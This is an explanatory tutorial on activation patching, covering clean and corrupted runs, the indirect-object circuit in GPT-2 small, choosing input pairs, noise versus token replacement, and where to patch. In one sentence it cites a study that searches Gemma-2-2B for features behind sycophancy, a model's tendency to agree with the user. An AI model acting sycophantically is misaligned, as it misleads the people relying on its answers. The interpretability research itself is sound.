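# How to use and interpret activation patching

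## What activation patching is and how one patch is made

Activation patching is an experimental technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two similar inputs that lead to different outputs, copies some of the numbers the network computed on one input into its run on the other, and measures how much the output changes. If replacing a small group of numbers turns the answer to one input into the answer to the other, that group carried information the answer depended on. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Researchers have used it mostly on language models, to study how they recall facts, do arithmetic or keep track of who did what in a sentence.

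One patch takes about ten lines of code, but designing the comparison and interpreting the result are harder. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) repeated several published experiments with different inputs and different measures of the output, and found that these choices could change which parts of the model looked important.

### The parts of a transformer

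Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split differs between models; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token has a position in the sequence. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

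A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It adds to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, then

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $m$ is what its MLP adds. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives a weight to its own position and to each earlier one, reads from them in proportion to the weights, and writes a transformed copy of what it read into the residual stream. It cannot read from later positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) works on one position at a time and moves nothing sideways.

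After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector at one place in the model during one run, such as the residual stream after layer 5 at the third token or the output of a single head. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, a researcher can swap one component's contribution and leave the others as they were.

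### Three runs

A model that knows its landmarks completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". The pair comes from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a short practical guide. Suppose the aim is to find where the model holds the information that the landmark is the Colosseum. The Colosseum prompt is then the clean input, on which the model shows the behaviour under study. The Louvre prompt is the corrupted input, matched to the clean one but changed so that the answer differs. The experiment needs three runs:

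1. In the clean run the model reads the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher stores its activations in a cache.
2. In the corrupted run the model reads the Louvre prompt, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run the model reads the Louvre prompt again, but at one chosen place the researcher overwrites the activation with the cached one from the clean run. The model computes everything downstream of that place from the altered state, with no further interference.

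This patch copies a vector from the clean run into the corrupted run, which is called denoising. If "Rome" becomes more likely relative to "Paris" in the patched run, the vector carried information about the landmark that later layers could use. If the relative likelihood doesn't change, either the vector lacked that information or the later layers could not use it while the other activations still indicated the Louvre. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same pair of runs with the copy going the other way, from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run, which is called noising. The two directions can give different answers.

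As a formula, let $h(x)$ be the activation at the chosen place on input $x$, and let $m$ be a measure of the output, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Write $m(x \mid h \leftarrow v)$ for a run on $x$ in which the vector $v$ replaces that activation. The effect of the patch is

$$E = m\big(x_{\text{corr}} \mid h \leftarrow h(x_{\text{clean}})\big) - m(x_{\text{corr}})$$

and dividing by the whole gap between the two unpatched runs gives the normalised effect:

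$$E_{\text{norm}} = \frac{E}{m(x_{\text{clean}}) - m(x_{\text{corr}})}$$

Suppose the measure is 5 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −1 in the patched run. The patch has moved the measure by 3 out of a gap of 9, so its normalised effect is one third, although the model would still answer "Paris".

A single patch can have a larger measured effect than that. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and measured the probability of the right answer. Corrupting the subject of the sentence lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, the residual stream at layer 15 on the subject's last token, brought back 8.7 points, a little under half.

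In code, the cache is a dictionary, and a hook does the overwriting. A hook is a function that the software calls whenever the model computes a particular activation. It can read or change the activation before the run continues.

```
clean, corrupted = "The Colosseum is in", "The Louvre is in"
site, pos = "layer 8, MLP output", -3     # -3 = last token of the landmark's name
cache = {}

def save(act):  cache[site] = act[pos].copy()
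def patch(act): act[pos] = cache[site]
def score(logits): return logits["Rome"] - logits["Paris"]   # at the final position

m_clean   = score(run(model, clean,     hooks={site: save}))
m_corr    = score(run(model, corrupted))
m_patched = score(run(model, corrupted, hooks={site: patch}))
effect    = (m_patched - m_corr) / (m_clean - m_corr)
```

The code counts the position from the end of the prompt because "Colosseum" and "Louvre" may split into different numbers of tokens, and patching between positions that don't correspond means little. Zhang and Nanda avoid the problem by choosing replacements with the same number of tokens.

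Two patches have predictable results, so they are useful for catching bugs. Overwriting an activation at the opening "The" must give an effect of 0, because the word comes before the prompts diverge and its activations can't depend on later tokens, so they are the same in both runs. Overwriting the residual stream at the final position after the last layer must give an effect of 1, because the model computes its next-token logits only from that vector.

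### Why copy from a matched run

Ablation is a simpler way to test whether a component matters. You set its output to zero, or to its average over some dataset, and see how the model's answer changes. But an activation usually carries several pieces of information at once. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the model's activations on the Colosseum prompt contain the information that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component can damage the answer by removing any of these, and you can't tell from the result which one was responsible.

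A patch from a matched run changes only what differs between the two inputs. The Louvre prompt keeps the language, the sentence form and the kind of question the same, so any effect must come from the change of landmark. Other prompts isolate other properties. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using "Il Colosseo è dentro" to find where the model represents the prompt's language, and comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" to find what selects the attribute the model recalls.

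Patched values also tend to keep the model closer to its normal states than zeros do, since zero is an arbitrary value for an activation. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and suggested that later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant. They instead replaced activations with averages over similar sentences.

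Patching between two similar prompts can miss components that the model uses in both. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a prompt about Angela Merkel's country paired with one about Joe Biden's. Patching between them can identify components that distinguish the two politicians, but a component that represents "the answer is a country" has the same output in both runs, so copying that output changes nothing. An effect of zero therefore does not show that the model could do the task without that component.

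### One operation, several names

Different research groups came to this operation with different purposes, and the literature still uses all their names for it.

Causal mediation analysis is the oldest of them and comes from statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also give patients headaches. If they take aspirin for the headaches and the aspirin affects the disease, aspirin is a mediator of the drug's effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and a language model's output. In its worked example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", "she" fell to 2.4% and "he" rose to 31.5%. In a patched run, the prompt still reads "nurse", but one neuron takes the value it would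 have had with "man". The neuron's indirect effect is the resulting change in the ratio of "he" to "she". Unlike a doctor, who cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug, a researcher can run the model on both prompts.

The term interchange intervention comes from Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They had trained BERT, an earlier transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They wanted to know whether it worked out the relation between two words, such as "dance" and "move", and then reversed that relation if the sentence contained "not". Probes, small classifiers trained on BERT's activations, could read the relation at 34 of the 36 places they tried. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. So Geiger and colleagues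 swapped vectors between examples and checked whether the answer flipped exactly when the hypothesised algorithm predicted a flip. After about 7 million swaps at one location, they found four groups of examples in which the model and the algorithm always agreed, the largest containing 98 of the 2,678 examples.

Meng and colleagues called their 2022 method causal tracing. They made the corrupted run by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, without a second prompt, and then restored clean activations one at a time. Later writers have used the term both for this noise-based version and for any copying of clean activations into a corrupted run, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term. It is still used, for example in *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which reproduces the causal-tracing results on Gemma-2-2B. Resample ablation usually means copying in the opposite direction,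 from the corrupted run into the clean one.

A newer usage of "activation patching" refers to steering methods. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests four "activation patching methods" called AlphaSteer, AdaSteer, AST and CAST, which change a model's activations so that it refuses harmful requests. The paper's abstract also calls them steering methods. They add or scale a fixed or learned direction to repair the model's behaviour, as a software patch repairs a program. None of them copies an activation from a run on a matched input, and their success or failure is weak evidence of where a model computes something.

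### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Much of what researchers know about the strengths and weaknesses of patching comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model must complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", the indirect object. To do this, it has to identify John as the giver and output the other name. Wang and colleagues studied the task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. On 100,000 such examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference (the right name's logit minus the wrong one's) averaged 3.56.

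Their explanation is a circuit, a set of components that together carry out the behaviour. It has 26 heads of several kinds, and a label such as 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero:

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and write a signal that the name has occurred before and where.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; S stands for subject) carry that signal to the last token, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John".
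- Name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) act at the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of the name they attend to.
- Backup name movers contribute little in an ordinary run but take over the copying when the name movers are out of action.
- Negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to names, but lower the logit of the name they attend to.

Two other kinds of head, previous-token heads and induction heads, supply the duplicate signal by a second route. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident when they removed all three name movers at once. They expected the behaviour to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. It is unclear why a model would learn negative name movers. They guess that these heads hedge, limiting the penalty in training when a confident answer is wrong.

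If the model selects the name that occurs only once, as the circuit suggests, a second "Mary" should cause errors. Inserting "Mary had a good day" between the two sentences made GPT-2 small rank "John" above "Mary" about 23% of the time, up from less than 1%.

### Sweeps and tests

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two uses of patching, exploratory and confirmatory. In exploratory work, the researcher patches each component of the model separately to measure its effect and find candidates for further study. Doing this for every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts. In confirmatory work, the researcher already has a proposed circuit and patches many components together, typically everything outside the circuit, to check whether the model still shows the behaviour.

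A sweep alone can miss many of the heads in a circuit. Zhang and Nanda swept the heads of GPT-2 small on 500 IOI prompts, using corrupted prompts that replaced the second "John" with "Mary", and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With logit difference as the metric, they found three of the four S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers, but only one of the three name movers and neither of the two duplicate-token heads. Every head they found belonged to the published circuit, so a large effect was a good lead in this case, but they missed enough heads that a small effect was poor grounds for ruling one out.

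Some confirmatory tests are stricter than others. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside their circuit with an average, the remaining 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference. They then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to check whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random or removed one kind at a time. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart in logit difference, compared with the intact model's logit difference of 3.56.

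## Choosing the clean and corrupted inputs

Zhang and Nanda's sweep of GPT-2 small missed two of the three name movers, partly because of the prompts. When they changed other names in the sentence instead, the same kind of sweep found all three name movers but none of the S-inhibition heads. Patching can detect only what differs between the clean and corrupted inputs, so the choice of inputs limits which components it can find.

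### What each change to the IOI sentence traces

Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the IOI sentence. The table shows only the three names in each prompt, in order, so the clean prompt appears as "John, Mary … John". The last column follows from what the clean and corrupted prompts in each pair have in common.

| Change | Names | Right answer | What patching traces | What stays hidden |
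|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | John, Mary … John | Mary | | |
| New names, same structure | Alice, Bob … Alice | Bob | Where the model represents the names themselves | That a name repeats, and where it first stood |
| Swap the roles | John, Mary … Mary | John | The indirect object's name and position together | Which of the two a component carries |
| Swap the positions | Mary, John … Mary | John | The indirect object's name | Its position, second in both prompts |
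| Break the duplication | John, Mary … Alice | None | Whether a name repeats at all | Whether a component tracks the repetition or the particular name that repeats |
| Replace all names | Alice, Bob … Charlie | None | All components that depend on the names | What each of them does |

Swapping the roles and swapping the positions both change the answer from "Mary" to "John", but only the role swap moves the indirect object from second place to first. A component with a large effect under the role swap and none under the position swap therefore probably carries position. (Heimersheim and Nanda's label for the position swap can mislead. It describes the names as moving while the subject stays the same, but in their example Mary takes John's place throughout the sentence.)

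The list omits "Mary, John … John", which moves the indirect object but keeps its name. This pair would isolate position, but the right answer is "Mary" in both prompts, so the output hardly changes. Using it would require measuring something inside the model, such as how much a name mover attends to each name. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that can generate corrupted prompts automatically, makes the same distinction. Three of its strategies change the answer and are for finding components. The other two, paraphrasing and adding a distractor, preserve the answer and are for checking that a circuit survives superficial edits. The toolkit logs a warning if a user tries to search for components with a pair that has no contrast.

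Another limitation of the role swap is that it changes only the last name, so patching any head at the first "John" or the first "Mary" has exactly zero effect, whatever the head does there.

The sweep that missed the name movers used this corruption. In the follow-up, Zhang and Nanda kept the second "John" and replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated random names, again averaging over 500 prompts. With logit difference as the measure, this sweep detected all three name movers, both negative name movers and no other heads.

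The circuit explains the difference. After the role swap, both names are still in the prompt, so restoring an S-inhibition head from the clean run can turn all the name movers back towards "Mary" at once, while restoring a single name mover recovers only that head's contribution. After the random replacement, "Mary" is no longer in the prompt, so redirecting attention can't recover the answer. Only restoring a head whose stored output already contains the name can do that. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different tokens in turn wherever a task allows it.

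### Two contrasts for multiple-choice questions

A model that answers a multiple-choice question has to work out which option is right and then produce that option's letter. A corrupted prompt with a different question might change both. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated these two steps with two corrupted versions of each prompt, both of which change the correct letter. One version swaps the letters of the right option and another option, leaving the texts where they were. The other swaps the two texts and leaves the letters where they were.

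They denoised the residual stream at the newline after an option, both for the right option and for the one it had been swapped with. Because the swap changed which letter went with which text, they tried patching each clean vector into the option with the same text and into the option with the same letter. They also compared copying the whole vector with copying only its component along the direction a probe had learned for telling right options from wrong ones. The scores are normalised effects on the logit of the clean answer.

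| What was copied, and to which option | Llama-3.2-3B, letters swapped | Llama-3.2-3B, texts swapped | Qwen3-8B, letters swapped | Qwen3-8B, texts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector, same text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole vector, same letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Probe direction, same text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Probe direction, same letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

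The letter swap alone would have made the whole-vector results hard to interpret, because in Llama matching by text and matching by letter both restored nearly the whole gap. Under the text swap, matching by text scored 0.70 and matching by letter scored 0.18, so in Llama the whole vector works best when it stays with its text. In Qwen, matching by letter worked better under the text swap. The probe's direction transfers by letter in both models and under both swaps, which makes this the best-supported result in the table.

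Wong and colleagues conclude that models first pick a winning option by its content and attach the letter later. The evidence for the early step is weaker than for the late one. A probe could read the winner's position as soon as the options ended, but patching the probe's directions at that point had a negligible effect. Patching them had a large effect only at the opening bracket just before the answer. The study covers two fairly small models and one prompt format.

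The inputs for other tasks can be split into parts in a similar way. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies how language models count the letters in a word, and corrupts the word, the letter to count, or both.

### What a usable pair needs

A patch copies an activation to a position, so corresponding words must be at the same positions in both prompts. Equal length doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the clean prompt starts with a two-token name, "and", and a one-token name, while the corrupted prompt starts with a one-token name, "and", and a two-token name. The prompts are the same length, but "and" is the third token in the clean prompt and the second in the corrupted one. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) therefore requires its paired five-word prompts to have all five word boundaries at the same token offsets and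 identical tokens after the subject.

The same study requires that each answer add exactly one token to the prompt and that the two answers be different tokens. A logit difference compares scores for the next token only. If the answers were "San Francisco" and "San Diego", and the tokenizer made "San" a separate token, the difference would be zero on every run.

The model should also answer both prompts correctly. If it fails on the clean prompt, there is no behaviour to restore. If it fails on the corrupted prompt, which is easier to overlook, it may favour a third answer or the clean one, and a patch no longer swaps one answer for the other. For their arithmetic experiments on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, Zhang and Nanda drew 200 prompts and discarded those where the model's top token was wrong.

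The measure needs to differ clearly between the clean and corrupted runs, because the effect is normalised by dividing by this gap. A chance shift of 0.1 counts as an effect of 0.5 when the gap is 0.2, but as about 0.01 when the gap is 8. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how language models infer things about drugs from parts of their names, compared real names with partly or wholly invented ones. It kept a set of four prompt versions only if all four had the same token length and the real name gave the right answer a probability at least 0.1 higher than the fully invented name did. This left 168 sets.

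Filters like these also narrow the claim. A result from the 168 sets that passed is about names that tokenize evenly and that the model treats differently. A paper should report how many candidates it dropped.

The two prompts should match in format as well as length. *CircuitSteer* (2026) illustrates the problem with a related method, which looks for features more active on one set of prompts than on another. It used multiple-choice prompts to search Gemma-2-2B for features behind sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. With ordinary web or Wikipedia text as the contrast, the search failed completely, and steering with the result had no effect. The contrast text was not multiple-choice, so the method could not separate features for sycophancy from features for answering multiple-choice questions.

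### When the inputs have different lengths

The safest response is to leave out pairs whose prompts differ in token count. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studied four ways of damaging a prompt but patched only the two that kept its length, word replacement and misspelling. The other two, deleting words and inserting distractors, changed the token count. Leaving them out keeps the patches interpretable, but the paper has no patching results for half the kinds of damage.

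Padding the shorter prompt is another option. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) inserted padding tokens inside each segment of its prompts until the segments lined up. The paper warns that padding may change the model's answer, and it discarded samples whose logit difference exceeded 5 in absolute value after alignment. Anyone who pads should run the padded prompts without patching to check that the behaviour is still there.

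Highly structured prompts allow a third approach. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used prompts with fixed section markers and matched positions between them by interpolation. If a section runs from token $a_{\text{src}}$ to $b_{\text{src}}$ in the donor prompt and from $a_{\text{dst}}$ to $b_{\text{dst}}$ in the recipient, the donor's position $p$ goes to

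$$p' = a_{\text{dst}} + \frac{p - a_{\text{src}}}{b_{\text{src}} - a_{\text{src}}}\,(b_{\text{dst}} - a_{\text{dst}})$$

Suppose a section runs from token 10 to 20 in one prompt and from 12 to 27 in the other. Token 14 in the first prompt is 40% of the way through the section, so it maps to token $12 + 0.4 \times 15 = 18$ in the second. The markers at the ends of the section line up exactly, but the tokens between them are matched only by relative position, so token 18 may well be a different word from token 14.

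*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) instead divides every example into spans that play the same role across examples. "Colosseum" and "Louvre" could both fill a landmark span, even if they take different numbers of tokens. The researcher then compares effects span by span.

Cutting both inputs to the same length is simpler than any of these, but it can produce results that look meaningful but aren't. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) presents a library for studying reward models, which score a whole answer instead of predicting the next token. Its two inputs are a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, usually of different lengths. The library copies activations position by position up to the end of the shorter sequence. Nadaf considers this correct when the inputs share a prompt and differ only in the answer.

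Over the shared prompt the activations are identical, so copying them does nothing. The whole effect comes from the answers, where the twentieth token of one overwrites the twentieth token of the other, and nothing makes those two tokens correspond. The model also computes its score at the final token, which causes a different problem in each direction:

- If the donor answer is longer, its final token lies outside the copied range. The recipient's final position receives a vector from the middle of the donor's answer.
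- If the donor answer is shorter, the recipient's final position keeps its own activation. Patching the last layer's MLP then cannot change the score at all, since no later layer can carry information from the patched positions to the final one.

Both problems could affect the library's published results. When Nadaf replaced the output of the first MLP in an 8-billion-parameter reward model for one pair of answers, the score changed by 30.31. The average gap between preferred and rejected answers, over 200 pairs of that type, was 6.4. This pair's gap may have been larger than average, but a change nearly five times the average looks more like the effect of scrambling the text than of exchanging one answer for another. The late MLPs had effects near zero, which Nadaf attributes to other paths making up for the loss. For the last MLP, a shorter donor answer would also produce an effect of zero,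 even without this redundancy.

### Adding noise instead of changing the words

In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues add Gaussian noise only to the embeddings of the key tokens, the vectors that enter the first layer. Every token keeps its position, so the clean and corrupted inputs stay aligned. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping the key tokens for similar ones of equal length, which they call symmetric token replacement.

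For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts that matched in length but had different answers. In GPT-2 XL, they restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, several adjacent layers at a time. With noise, the effects rose to a clear peak around layer 16, which fits Meng and colleagues' claim that MLPs in the early-middle layers recall the fact. With token replacement, the peak was barely visible. The noise peak was two to five times as high as the token-replacement peak, depending on how many adjacent layers they restored together.

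In the IOI task, adding noise to the second "John" removed the information about who was giving the milk, but it also stopped the name movers from clearly favoring one name. On clean prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the name movers attended just as selectively, but to "John", the right answer in the new sentence. When they added noise instead, attention to "Mary" fell to 0.26 and "John" received 0.21.

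Under noise, restoring the S-inhibition heads only partly undid this damage, bringing the logit difference to 0.49 on a scale where 1 is the clean run. The same restoration under token replacement brought it to 1.04. Noise also made head 0.10, a duplicate-token head that helps with the task, appear to harm it. The head is in the first layer, where it reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention to the first "John" largely disappeared.

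Another test used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 45. Replacing "45" with "01" picked out heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1, all of which other researchers had found by more elaborate methods. The heads found with noise had little overlap with these.

In GPT-J, token replacement gave sharper peaks than noise for addition and subtraction, by up to a factor of four, and the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication, so noise does not always exaggerate. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in training, but they call their evidence for this tentative and do not claim that the noise results for factual recall are illusory. They recommend token replacement wherever suitable tokens exist.

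Using noise also means choosing how much to add. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still produce the right answer, which leaves little for patching to restore. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied the amount of noise in GPT-2 small and found that an automated search returned different circuits at different noise levels.

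A noisy prompt has no right answer of its own, so a researcher who wants to measure a logit difference must supply the wrong answer. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) still uses noise and takes the wrong answer from the dataset. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the right answer is "Virginia" and the wrong one is "Milan". The paper keeps only facts for which both answers are single tokens and the clean and noisy runs differ enough.

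### Zeros and averages

Ablation needs no corrupted run, but it still requires choosing a replacement value. Zero is still used, even though it is an arbitrary choice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zeros in its main experiments, acknowledged this objection, and repeated the experiments with averages as a check.

The dataset used for mean ablation determines what information is removed. Averaging a head's output over many IOI sentences removes the particular names but keeps what the sentences share, including the fact that a name comes next. Averaging over ordinary text removes that too. A broad average can therefore reveal components that a matched pair misses because they behave the same way in both runs. This may be why *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than activation patching. The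 paper also lists the standard objections that an average can put the model into an unnatural state, affect performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model relies on.

The choice of replacement activations can shift results even on a familiar task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ablated the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI prompts and tested how well the resulting ranking identified the backup heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The ranking scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with random draws from the head's own activations, 0.70 with matched Gaussian noise and 0.75 with averages. Ablating heads one at a time was a mediocre way to find backup heads with all four replacements, so that conclusion doesn't depend on which one is used, but a claim based on the difference between 0.60 and 0.75 would.

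### Narrow pairs for exploring, wide pairs for confirming

For exploratory work, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow pairs, in which only one property changes. You learn more about what information a head carries from its response to the position swap than from its response to changing every name, which shows only that the head depends on the names in some way. Narrow pairs also reduce the tendency of denoising to detect too little and of noising to detect too much.

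A confirmatory test, by contrast, noises everything outside the proposed circuit, so the corrupted prompts must vary every property that the circuit is supposed to handle. Otherwise a circuit with missing parts can pass. Suppose someone tests an IOI circuit with the role swap and has left out the previous-token heads, which act just after the first "John". The activations there are the same in both runs, so noising those heads changes nothing and the test misses the omission. Replacing all three names would reveal the omission.

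The choice of corruption matters less when the options remove the same information. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four corruptions in ESM-3, a model of protein sequences, on the task of recognising a repeated stretch of a protein. The smallest circuit came from swapping amino acids for ones that commonly replace them in evolution, and the circuits from the other corruptions largely contained it. In the IOI experiments, by contrast, corrupting the second "John" removed the information about which name repeats, while corrupting the first two names removed the name "Mary". The sweeps with these two corruptions found mostly different heads.

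Even with wide prompts, the result depends on whether the replacement activations are an average or come from a single sentence. Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when the replacements were averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeated the test with activations from individual sentences of the same kind, and the circuit scored lower. When it used averages, the score rose with the number of sentences averaged. This is probably because a large average blurs the names together, while a single sentence feeds specific wrong names into the rest of the model, and the circuit has to produce "Mary" despite them.

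## Choosing where to patch

For one pair of 15-token prompts, GPT-2 small has 180 places to patch the residual stream and more than half a million places to patch a neuron. Patching a large part of the model's state, such as the whole residual stream at one position, often has a clear effect but doesn't show what in that state was responsible. Patching small parts is more specific, but testing them all takes many more runs. If the model spreads the information over several components, patching any one of them may also have almost no effect.

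### From the residual stream to a single feature

The table goes from coarse to fine. It describes denoising, and the counts are for GPT-2 small on a 15-token prompt.

| Location | Patches per prompt pair | What a large effect shows | What it lumps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering a layer, one position | 12 × 15 = 180 | At this depth, the position holds information that can change the answer | Everything the embedding and all earlier layers wrote there |
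| Attention output or MLP output of a layer, one position | 180 for each | The layer's attention or MLP writes such information at this position | 12 heads, or 3,072 neurons |
| Output of one head, all positions | 12 × 12 = 144 | The head writes such information somewhere in the prompt | The positions where it acts, and whether it looked elsewhere or read something different |
| Output of one head, one position | 144 × 15 = 2,160 | The head writes it at this position | Whether it looked elsewhere or read something different |
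| Queries, keys, values or attention pattern of one head, all positions | 144 for each | This part of the head's computation carries the difference | Everything upstream that feeds this part |
| One neuron, one position | 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 at each position | The neuron's value affects the answer on these prompts | Unrelated roles the neuron may have on other text |
| One sparse-autoencoder feature, one position | One per feature | One learned direction carries the difference | Whatever the autoencoder merged into that feature |

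Lincroft and colleagues note that in practice an experiment sweeps over layers, positions and prompt pairs, so these counts multiply. Sweeping the heads over 500 prompt pairs takes 72,000 patched runs. Sweeping every neuron at every position takes 552,960 runs for a single pair, so researchers often use gradients to estimate the results of such fine sweeps.

A large effect does not show that the patched component computed the relevant information itself. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component's output cached from the clean run already depends on clean activations from earlier layers. For example, restoring an S-inhibition head's output also restores information computed by the duplicate-token heads, because the S-inhibition head's output contains it.

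A small effect at a coarse location can also mislead, because contributions inside it may cancel out. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains name mover 10.0, which raises the logit of "Mary", and negative name mover 10.7, which lowers it. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the interpretability library TransformerLens, calculates how much each layer adds directly to the logit difference. The total for layer 10's attention is negative, so the name mover can't be detected from it.

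The two finest locations need some explanation. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. It computes a single number, and the MLP adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. If $f_k(h)$ is the strength of feature $k$ in activation $h$, and $d_k$ is its direction, patching that feature means replacing the corrupted activation with

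$$h_{\text{corr}} + \big(f_k(h_{\text{clean}}) - f_k(h_{\text{corr}})\big)\,d_k$$

Patching a single autoencoder feature changes that feature's contribution and keeps everything else in the activation, including the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The result depends on the autoencoder as well as the model, since another autoencoder may divide the same activation differently. A later section covers problems specific to patching along learned directions.

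### Inside an attention head

A head's output can differ between two runs because the head attends to different positions or because it reads different content there. Patching the parts of its computation separately can distinguish these. For each position $i$ the head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each from the residual stream at that position. Then

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O\,z_i$$

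where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The attention pattern $A$ sets how much position $i$ reads from position $j$, and the values are what it reads. Patching the pattern makes the head attend to the same positions as in the donor run while it reads the recipient's content. Patching the values does the reverse.

The role swap in the IOI task, which changes only the second "John" to "Mary", shows why it helps to patch a head's attention pattern and values separately. The keys and values at the first "John" and the first "Mary" are the same in both runs. The name movers copy one of these two names, so most of their difference between the runs must come from the query at the last token. If the published circuit is right, patching a name mover's pattern should therefore have a large effect, and patching its values a small one. The opposite should hold for an S-inhibition head,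 because in both runs it attends from the last token to the position where the name was changed.

The split works less well when the prompts differ in more ways. If the corrupted prompt no longer contains "Mary", a name mover's values have to be restored along with its pattern.

Single heads may not always be the right unit to patch. A 2025 research update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread lists as an open question how far heads in the same layer share the representation of a feature. If several heads represent a feature jointly, patching them one at a time will understate its effect.

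### Reading a layer-by-position heat map

Researchers usually draw a sweep of the residual stream as a heat map, with one cell for each layer and position. The TransformerLens notebook makes one for IOI from eight prompts, such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The corrupted version of this prompt ends with "Mary gave the bag to", so only one token differs. Each prompt has 15 tokens, including a marker at the start. The average logit difference is 3.55 in the clean runs and −3.55 in the corrupted runs. These values are symmetric because the corrupted set consists of the same eight prompts in a different order.

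The notebook patches the stream as it enters each layer. The table below sketches its result, with layer 0 at the top, and adds a last row for the stream after the final layer. The cells marked "fixed" have the same value in any model that can do the task.

| Residual stream | First ten tokens | Second "John" | "gave the bag" | Last "to" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering layer 0 | 0 (fixed) | 1 (fixed) | 0 (fixed) | 0 (fixed) |
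| Entering layers 1 to 7 | 0 (fixed) | High | Low | Low |
| Entering layer 8 | 0 (fixed) | Falling | Low | Rising |
| Entering layers 9 to 11 | 0 (fixed) | Low | Low | High |
| After layer 11 | 0 (fixed) | 0 (fixed) | 0 (fixed) | 1 (fixed) |

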